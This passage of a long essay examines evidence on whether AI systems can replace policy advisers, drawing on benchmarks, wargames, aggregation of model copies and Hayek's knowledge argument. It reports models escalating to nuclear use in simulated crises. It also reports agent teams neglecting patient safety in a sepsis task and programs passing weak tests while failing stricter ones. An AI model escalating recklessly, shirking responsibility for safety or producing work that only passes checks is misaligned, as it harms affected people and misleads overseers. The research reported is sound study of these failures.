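Advisers spend much of their week producing documents. These have no single right answer, but other professionals can compare them. OpenAI's GDPval test, built in 2025, uses such comparisons. OpenAI asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations, in nine large sectors of the American economy, to supply tasks based on their own work, along with the finished product. They averaged 14 years in their field. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which.

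For the government sector, OpenAI chose administrative services managers, compliance officers, supervisors of police officers and detectives, recreation workers, and social workers for children, families and schools. The list includes no policy advisers, although compliance officers read rules closely and apply them to facts. Lawyers, accountants and project managers, whose work is often closer to a ministry's, are listed under other sectors.

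In the original results, graders preferred the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to a professional's or called it a tie in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.4's only about one time in six. Stronger models have appeared since.

OpenAI designed GDPval and sells models that do well on it, but the blind comparison makes this less of a worry. A bigger limitation is that the model receives the relevant files and a full description of what the client wants. When the researchers cut most of the context from the instructions, GPT-5 did worse because it failed to work out what was missing. An official asked for "something on housing by Thursday" has to find out which minister is worried about what, and GDPval tests only the drafting that follows.

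The graders also judged each document as a product, and nobody was affected by the results. This is less fair for a plan to support a troubled family than for a spreadsheet, because an accountant can spot errors in a spreadsheet, while a well-written plan can still fail to help the family.

### Deciding individual cases

Governments decide millions of individual cases, such as asylum claims, benefit applications and appeals. Some of these cases have an answer that follows from the law, and AI does well on them. For *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the legal researchers Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a problem from an earlier experiment with federal judges, about which state's law applied to a car accident. They report that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for the judges.

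Their earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2025), used a case without such a clear answer, an appeal by a man convicted of war crimes. The experimenters varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported him. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o and sympathy did not, while the judges in the original experiment showed the opposite pattern. The experiment measures this difference well but doesn't establish which is the better judge. People who want judges to apply rules consistently will prefer GPT-4o, while those who think judges should soften a rule when it produces an unjust result may prefer the human judges.

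These experiments involve applying written rules to facts that someone else has already established. In benefits work, establishing the facts is often the harder part. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to identify fraud. The state later reviewed some 22,000 of the resulting fraud findings and reversed 93 per cent of them. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces failures like this one to designers who concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

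MiDAS followed rules that programmers had written, so its failure is poor evidence about language models. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that a statistical model could have helped New York judges decide whom to release before trial, cutting crime by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people. That success is also poor evidence about language models, because the model made one narrow prediction from hundreds of thousands of past cases and could not write advice. Researchers often overlook these differences between systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers on AI in government in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) and judged that 41 per cent drew broader conclusions than the system they had studied could support.

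### Summaries and policy memos

A policy memo typically summarises evidence, sets out options and recommends one. The best-known blind test by officials covers only the summarising. In early 2024 Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, had a language model and its own staff summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors, who did not know that a model had written some of the summaries, gave the staff's summaries 81 per cent of the available marks and the model's 47 per cent. The model's summaries tended to miss emphasis and context, and the assessors thought using them might create extra work.

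The regulator used Llama 2, a 2023 model far weaker than anything a government would choose now, so the scores are out of date. The method is still good, and a ministry could repeat it with current models in a few weeks.

The British government's AI team built Consult, a tool that sorts the public's replies to a consultation into themes. The Scottish Government tried it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures, and the British government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials. This is useful work that takes junior policy staff a great deal of time, and it is fairly easy to check, because an official can read a sample of the replies and see whether the themes fit.

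Tests of a complete memo, written for a real decision and graded by officials who do not know its author, are very rare. Their results would also be hard to interpret, because graders can judge whether a memo is clear, well sourced and responsive to objections, but usually can't tell whether its recommendation would have worked. They may also give a confident memo a high grade because it agrees with what they already believe. Tetlock's early findings suggest that experienced people's confidence in an expert can be a poor guide to the expert's accuracy. A high grade would therefore be good evidence that AI can write what officials regard as a good memo, but weaker evidence that its recommendation would work.

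### Simulated foreign policy crises

Recommending an action in a crisis depends heavily on judgement. Researchers have used war games, in which players act as a government and choose what it does, to study how models handle this task.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play it too. The models made broadly similar choices to the expert teams, but differed on many individual actions and could be more aggressive. Their choices also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion among imaginary team members. Those discussions were poor because the imaginary members agreed too easily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly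 change its choices.

The models in that study are now old. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender or give way fully. The models reasoned skilfully about deception and what the other side believed, so misunderstanding the game does not explain the escalation.

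Payne had no human players, so it is hard to say how unusual this is. People also take risks in war games that they would avoid in office, because nobody dies in a game. Even in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, a model that differs from the experts is not necessarily wrong. The experts have never managed a nuclear crisis with China, and the Vietnam War shows that experienced advisers can escalate badly too. The games do show that a model's advice in a crisis can change with details that should not matter, such as the setup of the simulation, and a government should know this before it asks for such advice.

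### Uneven ability inside one company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use AI agents, suggests that a system that is good at one task is not usually good at similar ones, which makes it harder to extrapolate from these tests. In October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that their success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

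The averages cover a wide range of results. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, which means watching for problems while a model learns. They succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Both are technical jobs at the same company, whose staff know exactly how to use the agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs, so a lack of spending probably did not limit the agents' performance.

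None of this is policy work, so the percentages can't safely be applied to a ministry. Monitoring a training run is most like watching a programme's data for early signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in rejected benefit claims. Writing serving code is more like designing a procedure that has to fit many existing systems. If success can differ threefold between two jobs in an AI company, a ministry can't assume that a system that drafts excellent briefings will also design a grant scheme well.

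A success rate of 46 per cent can still be useful if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. Someone who tries the agent first and does the task by hand when it fails spends about two hours per task on average (0.33 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.95). If nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, the person must either redo all the work or accept failures more than half the time. Programmers can often check an attempt by running the code, but an official has no comparable test for a draft strategy on youth unemployment.

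### What the benchmarks miss

Officials who want to choose an AI system often start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm and colleagues asked whether any existing benchmark for AI agents would tell a public body what it needs to know. They derived their criteria from research on public administration. A benchmark should:

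- test linked tasks that make up a whole process, so that an early mistake affects later steps
- use realistic tasks and data
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal demands
- report what the system costs to run
- report whether it treats different groups of people fairly

The researchers collected about 1,300 papers and used a language model to classify them, after checking a sample of 54 by hand. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 20.7 per cent of the papers reported cost, 1.9 per cent reported fairness, and one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested whole processes specific to the public sector. They covered court work, climate finance, logistics and security, so none was a general test of policy advice.

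The classification was rough. The language model and the human checkers agreed poorly on whether a benchmark tested a whole process, and the model answered yes about three times as often as the checkers. This strengthens the finding, since the model found no complete benchmark even though it applied that criterion more loosely. However, the model was stricter than the checkers on public sector relevance, so it may have missed a few benchmarks. The very low figures for fairness are more reliable because the model and the checkers largely agreed on them.

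Fairness matters more to a government than to most companies, because benefit claimants, unlike most customers, can't go elsewhere if they get bad service. A system could win most blind comparisons and still do noticeably worse for people who write in poor English, and a single average score would not reveal this. GDPval's tasks are realistic, but each one stands alone, so it can't show what happens when a compliance officer's small misreading becomes the basis for an enforcement decision months later.

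### From checkable work to advice

AI looks strongest where answers can be checked, for two plausible reasons. The first is that it may really be stronger there, because developers train models partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that pass a verifier, a dependable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Policy has few verifiers compared with mathematics and programming. The second is that researchers can demonstrate excellence only where they can measure it, so a model might give superb advice on pension reform without anyone being able to prove it.

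The evidence doesn't yet show which of these explanations is right, but forecasting offers some help. Few people would have expected computers to be good at it, since it mixes history, psychology and guesswork, yet the models went from trailing badly to matching the best human forecasters within about two years. That is a reason to doubt that political questions are beyond AI in principle. But forecasting is a favourable case, because developers can use the scores on forecasts to improve their systems, and advice on what to do rarely comes with such scores.

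Governments also seldom test whether their human experts' recommendations work better than an able generalist's, and when Tetlock tested experts, many did poorly. It would be unreasonable to reject an AI adviser for lacking a record that the current adviser lacks too. But human advisers have some advantages that don't depend on test scores. For example, their colleagues have seen how they behaved in earlier crises, and officials can ask them years later why they gave the advice they did.

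The case for substituting AI systems for experts is currently good for short-range forecasts, reasonable for writing well-specified documents and applying clear rules to agreed facts, and unproven for recommending a course of action. A ministry could gather better evidence at low cost by asking an AI system and its own officials to write memos advising on the same live decisions, each with a few predictions that can be checked within a year. The memos would be graded by officials who don't know who wrote them. The ministry could then check whether the memos they preferred also contained the more accurate predictions.

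## Whether many copies can stand in for one good judge

Suppose a ministry runs that test and finds that its best official writes better memos than the AI system. For what the official costs, the ministry could still run perhaps dozens of copies of the system, and it could run thousands if the decision mattered enough. Whether the copies could together match the official's work depends on how the ministry used them.

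A public body could divide a large job among the copies, so that each one reads a few hundred replies to a consultation. This works only if the job can be split into parts and someone checks that the results fit together. It could also ask every copy the same question and take the average or majority answer, which helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Or it could have every copy attempt the problem and keep the best attempt, but then it needs a way to verify which one is best.

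### Votes and averages

Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a vote is more reliable than a single opinion. In his jury theorem, voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If that chance is above one half, a majority is right more often than one voter, and the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

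When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If the 101 voters are each right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. This matters for questions on which the usual reasoning is wrong. If a model had predicted in early 2020 that a vaccine would take many years because earlier ones had, a large majority of a thousand copies would have given the same wrong answer.

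Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate next winter's hospital admissions. Each adviser's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the average combines *n* individual variances with *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of *r*σ² each:

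*variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n*

The average of *m* independent advisers would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

*m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

If *r* is zero, every adviser counts in full. Otherwise, the effective number of independent advisers cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however many there are. At *r* = 0.6, ten advisers count as 1.56 independent ones, and a million count as 1.67.

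The average of those million advisers is as accurate as a single judge whose typical error is about 23 per cent smaller than one adviser's (√0.6 ≈ 0.775).

### How similar the mistakes are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured *r* with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 freely available models. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two copies of the same model and 0.59 for two different models. Teams of 30 copies typically had an error only 1.7 per cent smaller than a single copy's. If the copies had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74 per cent.

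Copies of a model tended to miss a given question in the same direction and by a similar amount, even though they were not influencing each other. When the researchers let copies read each other's answers and revise their own, three rounds removed 93 per cent of the disagreement but left the shared error almost unchanged. A minister watching such a debate would have seen the copies reach a consensus with hardly any gain in accuracy.

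These models were small and weaker than those a government would use, but better models don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covered 349 models, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine larger models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel whose members erred independently. All nine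 models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy.

Forecasts from different companies' models can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. However, the method exaggerates the similarity because it compares all the models' forecasts on each question with the same outcome. Two forecasters who independently answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted.

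*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how much it helps to use models from several companies. Across 15 models on a mix of standard tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent advisers |
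|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 3 models from 3 companies (Spiro) | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 15 models from several companies (Chen) | Mixed standard tests | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| 9 models from 7 companies (Kohli) | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Even these figures may be too optimistic for the cases that matter most. Chen gave 67 models a set of hard mathematics problems, and every model failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but no way of voting among the models could have produced the right answer to any of them.

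Human advisers are not independent either. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Five advisers with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, roughly the same as Kohli's nine models. The tasks differ, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that a panel of models from several companies could be about as varied as a small human committee. Expanding the panel to a thousand members would not make it much more varied.

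A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote.

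### Pooled forecasts

Averaging has a better record in forecasting. In a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained a program on earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models. On 94 new questions, the weighted combination was more accurate than any single model. The individual models were much less accurate than the prediction market, even when Douven used the market's price from the date each model's training data ended.

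Even copies of a single model can help a little. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score by 6.6 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.142. That gain is useful and costs very little money, but it is far smaller than what ten independent forecasters of equal skill could offer.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weaker models could together beat a stronger one, using 70 forecasting models divided into 16 overlapping groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest member. This is the most direct support for the idea that several weaker models can replace a stronger one, but the researchers identified the successful pairs only after seeing the results. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28 per cent matched or beat the strongest model when combined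 using weights learned from past forecasts, and 6 per cent did so with a simple average. Adding a third model helped slightly, but a fourth and fifth brought no consistent improvement.

Variety seems to matter more than numbers here too. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best team used four different models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts were the least like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were so similar that they were almost interchangeable.

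Combining different models doesn't always improve results. In *ForecastGym* (2026), where lower scores are better, the average of four models scored 0.219, no better than the best single model's 0.217. The prediction market beat both with 0.176. A finance ministry would be sensible to buy a handful of different models, but ten thousand copies of one model would mostly be a waste.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

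Running many copies helps far more when a ministry can recognise a good answer. If each attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. A perfect verifier would let the ministry find a successful attempt whenever there is one. If the ministry instead picks one of the 100 at random, its chance of success is 5 per cent, the same as with a single attempt.

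Most real checks catch some errors and miss others. If 5 of 100 attempts are good, a reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones will on average accept 4.5 good answers and 9.5 bad ones. Only 32 per cent of the accepted answers are then good (4.5 ÷ 14). Making ten thousand attempts would not change this share, but reducing the reviewer's false acceptances to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general formula for this limit.

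Iyengar also shows why the 99 per cent is optimistic. Llama-3-8B, a small model, solved a typical mathematics problem 27 per cent of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61 per cent, because it almost never solved about a third of the problems, however often it tried.

Adding more AI judges may not help much, since a third of the wrong answers in one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

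*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows how large the gap between finding and recognising a correct answer can be. When a small model made 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem instead of 100, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The share for which a majority vote or a scoring model picked out the correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

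A strong model is also hard to replace when checking answers. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models chose among 32 attempts at computer tasks. A strong model, GLM-5.2, achieved 53 to 65 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice, while smaller models achieved 28 to 45 per cent. A ministry that saved money by using many weak copies might still need a good judge to choose among their answers.

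Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that some weak models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. The models' programs passed the standard tests but failed stricter ones. If accepting a faulty program did more harm than a working one did good, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

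### Policy questions that have a verifier

Proof checkers, programs that test every step of a mathematical proof, are among the few nearly perfect verifiers. Some government tasks are almost as easy to check. A program can confirm that a rota gives every vaccination clinic enough staff, or that new benefits software calculates the right payment in thousands of known cases. An inspector can visit an address to see whether a suspicious firm exists. On tasks like these, many AI attempts can substitute for an expert.

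Answers to other questions can be checked, but the checks are slow or expensive. Clinical trials, for example, showed which of the Vaccine Taskforce's seven vaccines worked. A ministry can likewise test a job-training scheme by offering it to a random half of the applicants. But it might manage only four such trials a year, so if an AI system designed 4,000 schemes, the ministry would still have to choose which four to test. Forecasts can be checked only after the event, which is too late to help choose between them but helps show which forecasters to trust next time.

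No verifier could check whether to send more troops to Vietnam or whether Chile should fix the peso. Each government could try only one option, and by the time the results were clear, it was too late to avoid them. People could disagree about whether school closures had succeeded even after seeing all the results. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a related problem in open-ended research, where an idea may look useless until circumstances change, so a test designed in advance can reject it.

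Analysts can still check parts of these questions. During the Vietnam War, Alain Enthoven's office found the false assumption behind the strategy of attrition. A thousand copies could look for such errors in every assumption of a plan, and an analyst could confirm each one they found. That would improve the advice, but it wouldn't settle what to do.

### Teams of agents

Most organisations divide work among many people, and this approach can also succeed with AI. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But it also cites research in which a single agent often did as well as a team of identical ones, and coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps depend on each other.

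A team can also lose something that each member has alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

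The teams' programs missed many more sick patients than single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points with two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they noticed that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. These differences statistically explained 84 per cent of the gap. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from experiments on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

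Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what the system needed to do to be safe and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. Teams that did both performed about as well as a single agent.

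On a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles, the gaps were smaller and the same remedy mostly worked, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The study used only Anthropic's models, and it measured how they chose between safety and cost more than how skilled they were. Still, its best teams roughly matched a single agent on safety, so the other eight agents added speed at most. The British government had a similar problem with responsibility in early 2020, when nobody had the job of planning for school closures.

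Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people and have to share something scarce, a situation closer to departments competing for a budget. In one experiment, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a limited computing allowance. Some jobs were much more valuable than others. With Opus 5, one agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent, and separate agents that couldn't achieved 7 per cent. Larger teams were also more passive. With another model, Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

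In a simulated clinic, each urgent patient had an agent that tried to get an appointment in a full calendar. When the medical facts arrived over several calls, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70 per cent of the time and a single coordinator 85 per cent. Missing information was usually not why the separate agents failed, since at least one of them had all the relevant facts by the end for 80 per cent of the patients they failed.

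Simple remedies worked well. Telling the team to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call raised its success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84. In the computing experiment, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator once they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. Both remedies required someone to decide beforehand what mattered most, and that is harder for a government cabinet than for a clinic.

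### Talent does not add up

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why small differences in talent can produce very large differences in pay. He observed that hearing a succession of mediocre singers is no replacement for one outstanding performance. Similarly, he argued that most patients would pay well over 10 per cent extra for a surgeon who saves 10 per cent more lives than the others.

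Having more workers is a good substitute for having talented ones when a government office needs more output. Two adequate officials, for example, can process about twice as many pension claims as one. It is a poor substitute when the government has to make a single decision well, such as whether to close schools this month, because ten adequate recommendations do not combine into an excellent one.

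The rest of Rosen's argument is more favourable to AI. Superstars earn so much partly because recordings and broadcasts let one performer reach millions of people at little extra cost. An AI adviser as good as the best human one would have the same reach, but the benefit would depend on the quality of the original. Copying a mediocre adviser would spread its mistakes just as easily, and governments would be more likely to fail in the same way at the same time, when they might otherwise have learned from each other's different choices.

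### More varied copies, or better ones

Supporters of the argument can reply that a ministry doesn't have to give every copy the same information and instructions. It could give one copy the hospital data and another the reports from head teachers, and ask a third to make the case against closing schools. If this reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.6 to 0.3, the limit on the effective number of advisers would rise from 1.7 to 3.3.

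*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that even a trivial difference can help agents coordinate. Groups of nine agents had to spread their requests between two services. When every agent received the same random number, too many made the same choice. When each received its own number, two of the models did much better as groups, although they chose each service about as often overall as before.

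Nine agents that share a false belief need different evidence to correct it. A random number can't do that, although it can stop them from all crowding into one queue. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, making the models' answers more random changed a team's error by about 1 per cent at most, and the benefit from giving each agent different instructions was too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Neither change gave the agents any new facts, but separate reports from hospitals and schools would, if someone collected them.

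Mixing models from different companies is cheap and worth doing, but adding more models soon brings little extra benefit. In Kohli's panel, five models typically provided 90 per cent of the independence that all nine did.

The strongest reply is to spend the compute on better answers instead of more copies, which already works in forecasting. At the median estimate, the world's chips might supply about 290 million digital workers. If expert work took a thousand times as much compute as ordinary work, the same chips would still supply about 290,000 experts, more than seven times the number of officials who make policy in Britain.

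At a thousand times the earlier price, each of these experts would cost $8,000 to $80,000 a day. That is far too much for drafting a routine letter but trivial for a decision about a lockdown. A government might use ordinary copies for most work and save the expensive ones for a few important decisions, much as it does now with its best people. The price would probably fall as models became more efficient.

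This plan assumes that judgement improves with compute as forecasting does. Extra compute helps most when a model can test its intermediate steps, as in mathematics and programming. On a question such as whether to fix the exchange rate, a longer analysis could find more risks and precedents. But if the model gives too little weight to one of those risks, it can repeat that mistake at every step, and a thousand times the compute may produce only a longer and more persuasive case for the wrong policy.

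## Local knowledge, missing feedback and conflicting values

Some critics would expect even that longer analysis to disappoint, however good the model, because they think policy depends on things that computing can't supply. Economists, planners and political scientists developed these arguments between the 1940s and the 1990s, mostly against human experts who hoped to run an economy or a city from an office. The arguments are that much of the necessary knowledge never reaches the adviser, that governments get too little feedback to learn what works, and that people disagree about what a policy is for.

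### Knowledge that never reaches the capital

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. No single mind ever has all the relevant facts, he wrote, because they exist as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge in many people's heads. If one mind did have them all, finding the best use of a country's resources would be purely a problem of logic. A powerful enough computer could then solve it.

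Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. He was more concerned with what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and statisticians lose them when they add together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that planners had to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

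The political scientist James Scott made a related argument about skill in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill and acquired intelligence with which people respond to a constantly changing environment (as quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics). In one of his examples, German foresters in the late eighteenth century began replacing mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and sell. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

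Put as an argument, the knowledge objection runs:

1. Good policy depends on facts about particular places and on practical skill.
2. Nobody has written down much of this knowledge, and people can't put some of it into words.
3. An adviser can reason only from what reaches it.
4. Therefore more intelligence in the capital can't replace what people on the spot know.

Hayek's solution was the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose. A government deciding whether to close schools has no such price, so it needs another way to collect local knowledge.

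A lot of local knowledge is unrecorded only because nobody has had time to ask for it, and AI might be able to collect it. In a country with 20,000 schools, a 20-minute conversation with every head teacher would take one official about four years. AI agents could hold all the conversations in an afternoon and compare the answers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagined AI doing the work of local investigative reporters so cheaply that it could look into problems affecting each person on Earth.

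Asking people matters because official documents leave so much out. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) examined every entry and found that the register described technical features but mostly left out the training staff needed, the discretion they used and how they dealt with uncertainty. The study covered only the register, so it could not establish how staff actually worked. An AI that read all 409 entries would not know this either until it talked to the staff.

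Scott's point about skill is harder to answer, because interviewers can't collect what people can't explain. But a machine may be able to learn a skill from examples even if nobody can state the rules. Language models learned to write idiomatic English this way. A system might learn to detect what an experienced nurse notices if it were trained on enough recordings of patients and records of what happened to them. For many kinds of practical work, no one has made comparable recordings.

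Hayek's argument is also compatible with some uses of AI. He thought the person on the spot needed information about the wider economy to make good decisions, and an AI adviser could supply that information to a head teacher or a local doctor. His objection applies mainly to governments that would use AI to move decisions to the capital. Scott, too, criticized a particular kind of government. In a passage that *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes, he blamed the worst disasters on a combination of simplified records, excessive faith in science, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it.

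### A local official hides an outbreak

Suppose a hospital doctor in a provincial city sees seven patients with the same strange pneumonia. She tells the local health official, who fears the consequences and reports a normal winter to the capital.

The official can falsify his own report, but he probably doesn't control the hospital's oxygen orders, the number of chest scans, staff absences or sales of fever medicine. An AI system that read data on all of these could notice that they didn't fit a normal winter. The reply to Hayek works well here because the evidence of the outbreak is already recorded, and people lack only the time to read it.

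The system would also raise false alarms. If it checked 300 cities every week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce about 156 false alarms a year (300 × 52 × 0.01). If a dangerous new disease broke out once every ten years, there would be about 1,560 false alarms for each real outbreak. The government would need somebody in the city to say which alarms to take seriously, and the doctor could do so in a short phone call if she felt free to speak.

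The Yale economist Charles Lindblom noted in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) that subordinates often deliberately misrepresent facts to their superiors. Using AI to read reports faster doesn't remove their reasons for doing so. Once officials learn that the central government tracks sales of fever medicine, they may start to distort those figures too, much as American officers inflated body counts in Vietnam.

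The real outbreak in Wuhan followed a similar course. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates about the new illness in a private group chat, and four days later the police reprimanded him. Li could put what he knew into words, and it stayed relevant long enough to pass on, but fear of punishment kept such knowledge from spreading. Neither Hayek's argument nor Scott's is about that fear. An AI that read everyone's private messages would have found the warning, but doctors who knew of such a system might have stopped writing warnings.

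AI could therefore overcome much of the knowledge objection in this case, but only if the doctor believed that speaking honestly would not harm her. Shulman suggests that officials could protect themselves by pointing to an AI's advice. That might help the official, who has to justify a decision, but the doctor needs protection from the official, which depends on laws and on who enforces them.

### One history to learn from

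Wiblin objected to Shulman that even an AI "trained on a million years of experience" could not know some things without experiments. He expected sceptics to accuse Shulman of thinking that social problems are as easy to solve as problems in physics or chemistry.

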